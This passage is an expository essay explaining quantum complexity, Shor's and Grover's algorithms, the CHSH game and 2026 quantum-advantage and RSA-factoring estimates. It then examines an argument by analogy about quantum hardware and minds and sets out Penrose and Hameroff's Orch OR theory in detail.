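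Mathematicians have proved that P lies inside both NP and BQP, because a problem that an ordinary computer can solve quickly needs no extra evidence, and a quantum computer can run any ordinary program. NP and BQP both lie inside PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But nobody has proved that any of these classes are different. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than both NP and BQP, and that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. A proof that BQP is larger than P would also show that PSPACE is larger than P, which has been an open question for decades.

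Some of the evidence for quantum speed-ups comes from "oracles", imaginary devices that answer a certain kind of question in one step. Researchers can often prove that quantum computers would beat ordinary ones if both had access to a particular oracle. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a result that shows how misleading this evidence can be about real computers. Adam Bouland and four colleagues constructed an oracle that puts BQP outside IP, the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. Without the oracle, BQP is inside IP, because IP equals PSPACE, which contains BQP.

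Beliefs about hardness can also turn out to be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Other researchers derived many hardness results from it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The post says it is safe to assume that the hypothesis is dead, although the blogger had not checked the proof. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P may well be smaller than NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a problem researchers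 have long considered a warm-up for P and NP, so even if the proofs are right, whether P equals NP remains open.

### How Shor's algorithm factors numbers

The mathematician Peter Shor discovered his factoring algorithm in 1994. Most of it is ordinary arithmetic. To factor N, choose a smaller number a that shares no factor with it, and consider the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders eventually reach 1 and then repeat. The number of steps until they first reach 1 is called the order of a, written r. If r is even, then N divides

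aʳ − 1 = (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1).

N cannot divide the first bracket, because the remainders would then have reached 1 sooner. If N doesn't divide the second bracket either, each bracket shares a factor with N, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly.

If N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, so r is 6 and a^(r/2) is 8. The brackets are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. If r is odd or N divides the second bracket, we choose another a. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the algorithm in a language for machine-checked proofs. It assumes that each attempt fails at most half the time, so three attempts are enough with a probability of at least 7/8.

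For a number with hundreds of digits, r can have hundreds of digits too, so listing the remainders would take far too long. The quantum computer is needed only to find r. It puts one group of qubits into a superposition of a huge range of exponents x and calculates the remainder of aˣ in a second group, which entangles the two groups. If it then measures the second group and gets a particular remainder, the first group is left in a superposition of the exponents that give this remainder, which are spaced r apart. Measuring the first group at this point would be useless, since it would give just one of these exponents at random.

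Instead, the computer applies the quantum Fourier transform, which sends each exponent to a superposition of all possible outputs, so each output receives an amplitude from every exponent in the series. These amplitudes cancel for most outputs but reinforce one another for outputs that match the spacing. Measuring the qubits therefore very probably gives a number from which a short classical calculation can recover r. The number of quantum operations grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, whereas the running time of the best published classical method grows faster than any polynomial.

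The algorithm works because the remainders repeat at regular intervals, and interference can reveal the interval. The machine never reads out all the remainders, even though the superposition contains every exponent. Aaronson warns in his blog's banner that quantum computers don't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

### Grover's square-root gain

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm applies to searches with no such regularity. Suppose one item in a trillion has some property, and the only way to find it is to test items. An ordinary computer needs half a trillion tests on average and may need the whole trillion. A quantum computer can begin with an equal superposition of all the items, in which each has an amplitude of one millionth. Measuring at this point would find the right item with a probability of one in a trillion, the square of that amplitude.

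In each step of the algorithm, the computer tests the items in superposition and reverses the sign of the right item's amplitude. It then replaces every amplitude with its mirror image across the average. The average is about one millionth, so an amplitude of minus one millionth becomes plus three millionths. Further steps at first add about two millionths each. After about 785,000 steps the amplitude is close to 1, so a measurement almost certainly gives the right item. The search takes about a million steps instead of a trillion because the algorithm builds up amplitudes, and a probability is the square of an amplitude.

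Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm that can only test items does fundamentally better than Grover's method. For 3-SAT with 100 variables, Grover's method reduces about 10³⁰ trials to about 10¹⁵, but every two additional variables still double the work. An exponential gain seems to need the kind of structure that Shor's algorithm uses. In *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, Swayne (2026) reports a proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis to this effect. The proof concerns how many times an algorithm must read its input, not its total running time.

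### What it costs to simulate a quantum computer

The direct way to simulate n qubits on an ordinary computer is to store all 2ⁿ amplitudes and update them after every operation. An amplitude is a complex number, and at standard precision its two parts take up 16 bytes. For 50 qubits this comes to

2⁵⁰ × 16 bytes ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bytes,

or about 18 petabytes.

A classical computer can also simulate a quantum one using much less memory but more time. The amplitude of any result is a sum over the sequences of intermediate states that lead to it, and the computer can calculate each sequence's contribution in turn, add it to a running total and then discard it. There are exponentially many sequences, so this is very slow, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which is why BQP lies inside PSPACE.

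A Turing machine can compute every function that a quantum computer can. It can calculate the probability of each answer the quantum computer might give and print the most probable one, which is always right if the quantum computer is right at least two times in three. A quantum computer therefore cannot solve the halting problem, however many qubits it has. This argument assumes that the numbers describing the quantum computer's operations are computable. A quantum computer can also produce truly random digits, which a deterministic Turing machine cannot, but producing random digits is not computing a function.

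An ordinary computer can simulate some quantum circuits quickly, even when all the qubits are entangled with one another. This is true of circuits built only from a set of operations called Clifford gates, because a small table is enough to describe each state they produce. To make a circuit hard to simulate, its designers have to add something outside this set, usually an operation called a T gate.

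### The CHSH game

Entanglement also has a proven advantage in some tasks that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. The best-known example comes from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) present it as a game in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*.

Two players, Alice and Bob, may agree on a plan but cannot communicate once play begins. In each round a referee tosses two coins to choose a bit s, which only Alice sees, and a bit t, which only Bob sees. Alice replies with a bit a and Bob with a bit b. They win by giving different answers if s and t are both 1, and the same answer otherwise.

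Suppose that they use no quantum systems and no randomness. Alice's plan then consists of an answer a₀ to question 0 and an answer a₁ to question 1, and Bob's consists of b₀ and b₁. To win every round they would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts the inequality. Every plan therefore loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions, so the players win at most 75% of rounds. They can reach 75% by always answering 0. Random choices don't help, even if the players share a list of random numbers, because this amounts to picking one of these plans at random in each round.

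Now let each player hold one of two qubits in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each player measures their own qubit at an angle that depends on the question and reports the result. If the qubits are polarised photons, the angle is the orientation of a polarising filter. When Alice measures at angle α and Bob at β, the amplitude for both to get 0 is

(cos α cos β + sin α sin β)/√2 = cos(α − β)/√2.

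The amplitude for both to get 1 is the same. Squaring the two amplitudes and adding the results gives a probability of cos²(α − β) that the answers agree. Alice uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1. Bob uses 22.5° for question 0 and −22.5° for question 1.

| Alice's question | Bob's question | To win, answers must be | Angle between measurements | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
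| 0 | 0 | the same | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1 | the same | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 1 | 0 | the same | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 1 | 1 | different | 67.5° | 85.4% |

In the last row the answers agree with probability cos² 67.5°, about 14.6%, so they differ with probability cos²(π/8), or 1/2 + 1/(2√2), about 85.4%. An inequality proved by Boris Tsirelson implies that no other entangled state or choice of measurements would do better.

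The players still cannot send each other messages. Alice gets 0 and 1 equally often whatever angle Bob chooses, and the agreement appears only when someone compares their answers. Cleve and colleagues also describe a game that players with entangled qubits win in every round. Alice fills in one row or column of a three-by-three grid with bits, and Bob fills in one square of that row or column. Each row must have an even total, each column must have an odd total, and Bob's bit must match Alice's. No complete grid can meet these conditions, since the sum of all nine squares would have to be both even and odd. Players without entanglement therefore lose at least one round in eighteen on average.

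Entangled hardware can produce joint behaviour that separated classical parts cannot, even with faster processors. But a single ordinary computer that sees both s and t can win every CHSH round by answering a = 0 and b = 1 when both questions are 1, and zeros otherwise. With a source of random numbers, it can also imitate the entangled players exactly, including their losses. Alice and Bob could do the same without entanglement if Alice could send Bob her question. The limit on classical players therefore comes from the ban on communication and has nothing to do with computability.

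### Quantum hardware in 2026

Factoring a large number is beyond existing quantum computers, so experimenters look for simpler tasks that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. Completing one would demonstrate "quantum advantage". The most common task is random circuit sampling, in which a quantum computer runs a randomly chosen series of quantum operations and outputs strings of 0s and 1s. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the computer has to produce the strings with roughly the right frequencies.

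In 2019 a Google team did this with 53 superconducting qubits. Their machine took about 200 seconds to produce a million strings, and they estimated that the best supercomputer would take 10,000 years. That estimate assumed one particular classical method. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) describes a later simulation that took 304 seconds on a Chinese supercomputer with 41.9 million processor cores, although its aim differed somewhat from the original experiment's. Other researchers eventually produced better samples than Google's in less time than the quantum machine took.

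In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) argues that this defeat has misled people. Later experiments used up to 83 superconducting qubits or 98 trapped ions. To his knowledge, classical simulations have matched only the 2019 experiment, though a 56-qubit experiment from 2021 may be within reach. The machines are noisy, with fidelities (the overlap between the actual and intended quantum states) of around 0.1% for superconducting qubits and 10% for trapped ions. Even 0.1% is far higher than a random state would achieve, and no known classical algorithm reaches it efficiently as circuits grow.

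The results are hard to check. The usual score requires the ideal probability of each string, which ordinary computers cannot calculate for the hardest circuits, so the teams extrapolate from smaller or simpler ones. Hangleiter defends this as normal experimental physics and compares the evidence to tests of the CHSH inequality in the 1980s, which were convincing but still had loopholes. When he informally asked scientists in the field whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half said yes. He also acknowledges that the task is almost useless.

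IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve the checking problem. IBM (2026) announced on 30 July that it had run a circuit of 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. A logical qubit is one that an error-correcting code stores across several physical qubits. The circuit consisted mostly of Clifford gates and contained error-detecting checks, so the team could establish a minimum fidelity without simulating the hard part.

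Other researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all the samples from the announced circuit. The calculation took little computing power because the circuit's qubits were arranged in a line, so the experimenters moved to a ring of 64 qubits with 314 T gates. Qiu, Qing and colleagues then reproduced that version on eight graphics processors (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). They needed 864 seconds, compared with 870 for IBM's machine, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for IBM's.

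They did the same in 1,265 seconds for an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates, for which the experimenters had estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. The very strong entanglement of the circuit's final state made the simulation easier, because it meant that half of the output bits were equivalent to fair coin tosses. Once these were chosen, the rest could be sampled from a state with 2³⁵ amplitudes, which fitted in the memory of two processors.

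For the 64-qubit version, Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the error checks. The designers could put T gates only where they would not trigger a check, and most of these places were near the end of the circuit, where a T gate makes simulation only slightly harder. Only one of the 314 was in the first 50 of 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues also found cases where checking does not make simulation easier, so a better design might avoid the problem.

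Other claims of quantum advantage have had mixed results. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that IBM's 127-qubit simulation of interacting magnetic spins did not establish a clear advantage. *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about circuits designed to favour one output string, but leaves open whether anyone could construct harder ones. IBM and the company Algorithmiq also announced a simulation of an irregular quantum material. IBM (2026) reports that eight months after its release as a public challenge, no classical method had reliably reproduced the results across the whole range.

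*The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) distinguishes claims about how difficulty grows with size from claims about a particular experiment. A better classical algorithm can overturn a claim about one experiment without showing that quantum circuits are easy to simulate in general. Hangleiter's case is strong because several years of attempts to simulate the larger random circuits classically have failed, but no finite experiment could prove that an efficient classical method doesn't exist.

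### Estimates for factoring

The usual target is RSA-2048, encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simple estimate in which Shor's algorithm would need 4,096 logical qubits and 3.4 × 10¹¹ operations. To keep errors rare enough for a computation that long, each logical qubit would need 729 physical qubits, or about 3 million in total.

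More careful designs need fewer qubits, and the estimates have fallen quickly. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 2021 design required 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the number to under a million, and a 2026 design by Paul Webster and colleagues, cited in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), uses 100,000. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives between about 67,000 and 102,000 for RSA-2048, depending on how many operations run in parallel. Its smaller totals are for a different kind of encryption. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, but assumes a type of superconducting qubit that never has one of the two basic kinds of error.

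All of these designs exist only on paper. Hangleiter thinks the next generation of machines may manage up to a million operations on 100 logical qubits. Breaking RSA would take a few thousand logical qubits and billions of operations. The gap is large, but the falling estimates make it look like an engineering problem.

A fast classical method for factoring would remove the quantum computer's advantage. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found one. In early December, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the paper at the centre of the speculation did not concern RSA. Some experts found the rumours credible partly because no theorem rules out such a method.

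### The argument by analogy

These results suggest an argument against assuming that an ordinary computer could have a mind. Factoring doesn't depend on material, in the sense that the right answer is the same whatever machine finds it. But if the standard beliefs about complexity are correct, only quantum hardware can factor large enough numbers in a reasonable time. So even if only a mental state's causal role matters, as functionalists hold, it doesn't follow that ordinary hardware can fill that role, because the role might include a task that is feasible only on quantum hardware. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks that thinking and feeling require, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to exploit any useful physical effect in living cells.

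The CHSH game gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about complexity. Suppose a certain experience requires distant parts of a system to coordinate without exchanging signals. A classical copy could match the system's behaviour by sending signals, but its parts would affect one another differently, which would matter to a functionalist who defines mental states by causal organisation.

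In either version, quantum hardware would matter only because nothing else could do the job. Chandaria and colleagues call this an indirect constraint on the material. They contrast it with a direct constraint, on which the mechanism itself is essential to consciousness and another mechanism would not do even if it filled the same role. The argument by analogy is therefore compatible with functionalism, but it needs several further premises:

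1. The task must really be infeasible for classical hardware. For factoring this is a well-supported belief, not a theorem. For the CHSH game it is a theorem, but only if the parts have to respond before a signal can travel between them. Light crosses a 15-centimetre brain in half a nanosecond, while a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so electronic parts would have plenty of time to exchange signals.

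2. Some mental state must depend on the task. The existence of hard problems does not show that minds solve them, just as the existence of heavy objects does not show that people can lift them.

3. An approximate or usually correct answer must not be enough. Ordinary computers often handle typical cases of a hard problem well, and a mental state might need nothing better.

4. The advantage must be large at the sizes and speeds that matter in a brain. Grover's algorithm would take about a million steps to search a trillion items, which at a millisecond per step is roughly 1,000 seconds. An ordinary processor that tested one item every nanosecond could check all trillion in the same time.

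5. If the argument is about human minds, brains must be able to create the necessary quantum states and keep them intact for long enough to use them.

6. If the conclusion is that no artificial system could have a mind, then no artificial system can be able to perform the task. The analogy itself counts against this premise, because its examples of special hardware are machines that people have built or are trying to build.

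## Penrose and Hameroff's theory in their own terms

A quantum computer could do some tasks much faster than an ordinary one, but a Turing machine could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can. Penrose believes human understanding goes beyond what either machine can do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that no program could have a mathematician's understanding. Since a mathematician's brain is a physical object, he inferred that some process in it is non-computable. He found no suitable process in known physics, so he set out to describe what a better physics might contain.

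Penrose did not know where in the brain such a process could take place. Hameroff read the first book and wrote to him suggesting microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that support cells and help move material within them. They met in Oxford in 1992 and developed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They worked out a detailed model in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996), then revised it and replied to their critics in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014).

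### Six separate claims

Orch OR combines six claims, and each could be false even if the others were true.

| Claim | What follows if only this claim is false |
|---|---|
| Human understanding is not computable. | Collapse could still produce experience, but the mind would give no reason to look for non-computable physics. |
| Known physics is computable. | The brain could do something non-computable without any new physics. |
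| The missing physics lies in the collapse of quantum states. | The non-computable process must be somewhere else. |
| Gravity causes the collapse. | Something else might cause it, but the calculations about the brain lose their basis. |
| Organised collapses occur in microtubules. | Another part of the brain might use the same physics. |
| Each organised collapse is a moment of experience. | Microtubules might explain understanding but not why anything feels like something. |

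The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a similar link between gravity and collapse before Penrose did, and one can accept such a link without taking any view about consciousness. But Penrose and Hameroff's theory depends on all six claims, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

Physicists use two rules for how a quantum state changes. An isolated system follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and never turns a superposition into a single result. When someone measures the system, physicists use the other rule, which gives one result at random. But a measuring device is made of the same kinds of particles as everything else, so it ought to follow the Schrödinger equation too. This conflict is called the measurement problem. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated it by imagining a cat that is shut in a box and dies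 if a radioactive atom decays. By his equation alone, the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead.

A quantum computer follows the Schrödinger equation until someone measures its qubits. Penrose accepts that this evolution is computable. Measurement adds randomness, which does not help him explain how mathematicians understand proofs, because understanding a proof is different from guessing correctly.

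He therefore proposes objective reduction, in which collapse is a real physical event that needs no observer and whose outcome can depend on something non-computable. Hameroff and Penrose say no experiment has revealed this non-computable influence because a quantum system normally becomes entangled with its surroundings. The surroundings then take part in the collapse, and their random state hides any pattern in the outcome. The influence could be seen only in a system that stays isolated until it collapses by itself.

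In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, a memoir of his work on the theory, Hameroff (2014) writes that "noncomputable Platonic values" in the geometry of space-time affect which alternative survives. He and Penrose have not supplied a law that determines this, so it is hard to say what pattern of outcomes would count as evidence for the claim.

Penrose's position is thus quite different from the idea that the brain uses quantum effects to compute faster. Hameroff and Penrose do think that cells may benefit from fast quantum computing, and that this probably happens in microtubules throughout biology, but they consider it unconscious. On their account, this kind of computing evolved first, and genuine understanding came much later, when some organisms could keep large superpositions isolated until they collapsed.

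### The collapse rule

In general relativity, mass curves space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places is also in a superposition of two slightly different space-times. Physicists have no accepted theory of such a combination. Penrose thinks it is unstable and lasts on average for a time

τ ≈ ħ/E_G.

Here τ is the average lifetime of the superposition and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the object's two distributions of mass. If the distributions have the same shape but different positions, E_G is the energy needed to start with them coinciding and pull them apart against their gravitational attraction. As in radioactive decay, an individual collapse may come sooner or later than the average.

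Displacing more mass increases E_G and shortens τ. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat's superposition would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The superposition of a crystal cube ten micrometres across, displaced by the width of an atomic nucleus, might last seconds or minutes, so experimenters are close to being able to test the rule.

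The authors often take 25 milliseconds as the length of a conscious moment, because a brain rhythm that accompanies consciousness, called gamma synchrony, repeats about 40 times a second. The rule then gives

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J.

The random thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about a trillion times larger, and critics asked how anything so weak could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G does not push anything. It is an uncertainty in energy that fixes how long the superposition lasts, and the alternatives have almost the same energy, so it takes practically no work to select one. (In this reply they put E_G at about 10⁻²⁹ joules, more than two thousand times what their own rule gives, but the argument works equally well with the smaller value.)

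### How many tubulins a conscious moment needs

Microtubules consist of units of a protein called tubulin, each with about the mass of 9,000 carbon nuclei. To estimate E_G, the authors treat tubulin as a collection of such nuclei, each in a superposition of two positions a few femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). This is roughly the size of the nucleus itself, and the self-energy for one nucleus is then about Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius:

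(6.7 × 10⁻¹¹) × (2.0 × 10⁻²⁶)²/(2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ J.

A 25-millisecond event therefore needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei, or 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose round more coarsely and get 2 × 10¹⁰. A 500-millisecond event needs a twentieth as many, about 10⁹.

The answer depends heavily on how the mass is modelled. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose also did the 500-millisecond calculation for tubulin as a pair of smooth spheres, which gave 6 × 10¹³ tubulins, and as a collection of separate protons and neutrons, which gave 5 × 10⁹. They preferred the figure for nuclei because that model gives the highest energy and so the earliest collapse.

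But this figure assumes that each nucleus has a sharp position. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged a large uncertainty about how spread out the nuclei are. If a nucleus is spread over a region much wider than its displacement, the two distributions of mass almost coincide and E_G is far smaller. For a sphere of radius a displaced by a much shorter distance r, the 1996 formula gives roughly Gm²r²/2a³. A spread of five picometres, which is modest for an atom in a solid, would reduce E_G by a factor of more than ten billion. A 25-millisecond event would then need about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, three times as many as the whole brain contains by Hameroff and Penrose's figures.

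The number of tubulins per event did not change between 1996 and 2014, but the numbers used to convert it into neurons did.

| | 1996 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 500 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |
| Tubulins needed | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tubulins in a neuron | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Share assumed to take part | 1% | 0.1% |
| Neurons needed | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Both results are close to other scientists' estimates that perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 neurons are active in a conscious thought. The agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured the share of tubulins that take part. Penrose and Hameroff justify a small share by analogy with superconductors, in which only a small fraction of the components are in the collective quantum state. With the 1996 assumptions, a 25-millisecond event would need 200,000 neurons, and with those of 2014, a 500-millisecond event would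 need 1,000.

### From changes of shape to electron spin

Tubulin also has to store a qubit. In the 1996 model, an electron could occupy either of two positions inside a water-repelling pocket of the protein, and each position corresponded to a different shape of the whole molecule. A tubulin in superposition had both shapes at once. Hameroff et al. (2002) added possible routes for electrons between ring-shaped groups of atoms in the protein, but still treated the protein's shape as the basic unit of information.

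By 2014 the theory no longer relied on tubulin changing shape. Laura McKemmish and colleagues had objected that switching tubulin between shapes would take too much energy and produce too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed and called their earlier illustrations unintentionally misleading. In the revised model, the qubit is a pattern of dipoles along a spiral path of rings that runs through many tubulins. A dipole here is either a small separation of electric charge or the magnetism from an electron's spin, and they now favour spin.

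This solves the problem of heat but makes the gravitational part of the theory harder to apply, because the collapse rule depends on displaced mass and electrons have very little. Penrose and Hameroff argue that moving an electron by a nanometre would shift nearby nuclei by a few femtometres, the displacement they use in their calculation. But flipping a spin need not move the electron at all, and they admit that its effect on the nuclei is less clear. Unless the flip moves the nuclei enough, the estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins does not apply to the spin qubit they prefer.

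Penrose and Hameroff also proposed a new explanation of the 40-hertz rhythm. Collapses at irregular times, like radioactive decays, would not produce a steady beat. But if a superposition combines two states that oscillate 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 times a second, the combination rises and falls at the difference, 40 times a second. In this version, the superposition collapses into an ordinary oscillation at this slower rate. The quantum state might then have to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is much easier to achieve than 25 milliseconds.

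The suggested numbers do not fit together well, though. Penrose and Hameroff require the superposition to last much longer than one of the fast oscillations, but at ten million a second each oscillation takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, ten times longer than the suggested event of 10⁻⁸ seconds. Such an event needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. They say this would involve one per cent of the brain, but that requires about one tubulin in twenty to take part. With their usual share of one in a thousand, it would involve about half the brain's neurons. They describe the new version as tentative and all their numbers as extremely rough.

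### What "orchestrated" means

If Penrose is right, collapses happen everywhere in nature. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that each one comes with a trace of experience, which they call proto-conscious. In a stone or a glass of water, the collapses are random and carry no information, so they do not add up to a mind. An orchestrated collapse ends a quantum computation that contains organised information, and it happens before the random surroundings can interfere. Orch OR reverses the old idea in physics that a conscious observer makes the quantum state collapse. In the theory, the collapse comes first, and consciousness is the experience that comes with a suitably organised collapse.

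Penrose and Hameroff postulate the link between collapse and experience. The collapse rule gives the time of a collapse, but doesn't imply that the collapse should feel like anything. The postulate appeals to them because one collapse affects the whole entangled state at once. If that state extends over many neurons, the sight, sound and smell of a scene could belong to a single experience even though different parts of the brain process them.

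In the 1996 version of the theory, microtubule-associated proteins did most of the organising. These proteins attach to microtubules at particular places and link them together. Hameroff and Penrose compared these places to the nodes of a vibration, the points that stay still. A neuron could change where the proteins attach and so influence which patterns of tubulin states are possible and how likely each is. Hameroff recalls likening the proteins to the frets of a guitar and suggesting the word "orchestration" to keep the musical theme. In the later version, signals arriving at synapses and memories stored in the tubulins also shape the computation.

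Information must get into and out of the microtubules, but any contact with the surroundings threatens the superposition. Penrose and Hameroff therefore suppose that isolated quantum phases alternate with classical phases, perhaps 40 times a second. Inputs arrive in a classical phase, the quantum state develops, and its collapse leaves a definite pattern that the cell can use. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that the quantum state could spread to other neurons through gap junctions, small channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells. They think microtubules in different neurons might also become entangled without gap junctions.

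### How a collapse could change what a neuron does

In the standard model of a neuron, the dendrites and cell body add up incoming signals, and the cell fires if the voltage at the start of its output fibre reaches a threshold. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the quantum computation happens in the dendrites and cell body while they combine these signals. The tubulin states left by the collapse would then help determine whether and when the neuron fires. They could also affect learning, because microtubules carry materials to synapses.

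Penrose and Hameroff argue that the standard model of the neuron is missing something, citing recordings of cortical neurons whose firing threshold varied considerably from one spike to the next. This variation suggests that total voltage is not the only thing that determines when a neuron fires. But ordinary chemical differences inside a cell might also produce it, and the recordings are not specific evidence for microtubules.

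Hameroff's *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012) applies the theory to a problem about timing. People respond to events before the brain activity that seems to accompany conscious perception occurs, which suggests that consciousness comes too late to control the response. Penrose had speculated that entanglement might let a conscious event have effects slightly earlier in time. He and Hameroff accept that entanglement alone cannot send ordinary information into the past. In standard quantum mechanics, combining entanglement with ordinary signals does not make this possible either. The collapse rule and the tubulin calculation do not depend on Penrose's speculation.

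### Why an anaesthetist chose microtubules

Hameroff became interested in microtubules before he studied anaesthesia, while working in a cancer laboratory as a medical student in the early 1970s. He watched microtubules pull chromosomes apart in dividing cells, and he remembers asking how they "knew" where to go and whether they might work like computers. He then met Burnell Brown, the head of anaesthesiology at the University of Arizona, who told him to study anaesthetics if he wanted to understand consciousness. Brown gave him a 1968 paper reporting that anaesthetics make microtubules disassemble.

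Anaesthetic gases were a promising clue because they remove consciousness while leaving much other brain activity intact. Their potency also closely matches how well they dissolve in an oil such as olive oil. Later work showed that they bind inside proteins, in water-repelling pockets where electrons can move between ring-shaped groups of atoms. Tubulin has such pockets, and Hameroff came to think that the gases stop consciousness by disturbing the electrons there. But many other proteins have similar pockets, so this chemistry alone does not show that tubulin is the important target.

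Hameroff was also impressed by how much computing microtubules might do. Researchers in artificial intelligence estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ operations a second, from 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand synapses each, switching a hundred times a second. Hameroff calculated that a single neuron could reach the same figure if its 10⁹ tubulins switched ten million times a second, which would give the whole brain 10²⁷. Then someone asked him how this extra computing would explain love or pain. He had no answer, and the same person recommended *The Emperor's New Mind*.

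In their 1996 paper, Hameroff and Penrose also argued for microtubules because they are common in neurons, have a regular, crystal-like structure, and help to organise the cell and its synapses. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that patients who take colchicine, a gout drug that interferes with microtubules, do not lose consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the drug does not pass from the blood into the brain, and that it severely impairs animals when injected there directly. This answers the objection, but any theory in which neurons need working microtubules would predict the same harm.

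### The authors' predictions

In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose reviewed a list of twenty predictions from 1998 and found evidence for six. Three of these concerned very fast vibrations in microtubules, phases of quantum coherence and the emission of coherent light, and the evidence they cited for all three came from one research group, led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay in Japan. The others were that psychoactive drugs act on microtubules, that drugs which stabilise microtubules may help against Alzheimer's disease, and that gap junctions synchronise neurons. These last three could be true even if the brain made no use of quantum states.

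Some of the other predictions were less successful. Penrose and Hameroff had expected microtubules in cortical dendrites to be mostly "A-lattice", an arrangement of tubulins that they thought best for quantum computing. Studies of mouse brains found mainly another arrangement, the B-lattice. They responded that these microtubules contain some A-lattice regions and that a small fraction might be enough. They had also predicted that a protein gel would surround microtubules and protect their quantum states, but in 2014 they called this a moot point because Bandyopadhyay's results suggested that no gel was needed.

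The theory also makes more distinctive predictions. Isolated superpositions in the laboratory should collapse after a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G. Perception should be faster when it involves more neural tissue, although Penrose and Hameroff cannot say how much tissue a perception involves. They also predict that animals living about 540 million years ago had enough microtubules for an orchestrated collapse in less than a minute, and they speculate that primitive consciousness sped up evolution in that period. They concede that it is almost impossible to determine whether extinct animals were conscious.

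Hameroff proposes a simpler test in *Orch OR*, a page about his research. The theory would be false if microtubules showed no quantum effects, or if anaesthetics did not dampen them. This test could show the biological part of the theory to be wrong, but passing it would provide no evidence that gravity causes collapse or that the outcome is non-computable.

### What the authors say about artificial systems

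Penrose directed both his books against "strong AI", the view that all mental processes are computational. If his argument is sound, neither a better program nor a conventional quantum computer would give a machine genuine understanding. Hameroff used to tell researchers to simulate a paramecium before trying to simulate a brain. A paramecium is a single cell that swims, finds food and mates without any synapses, and he thinks it uses its microtubules to do so.

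*Neuroscience needs a revolution*, a University of Oxford web page that presents Orch OR and cites a 2022 paper by Hameroff, similarly criticizes the simple model neurons that AI systems imitate. It calls them "zombie neurons" and suggests that they may be suitable only for non-conscious functions.

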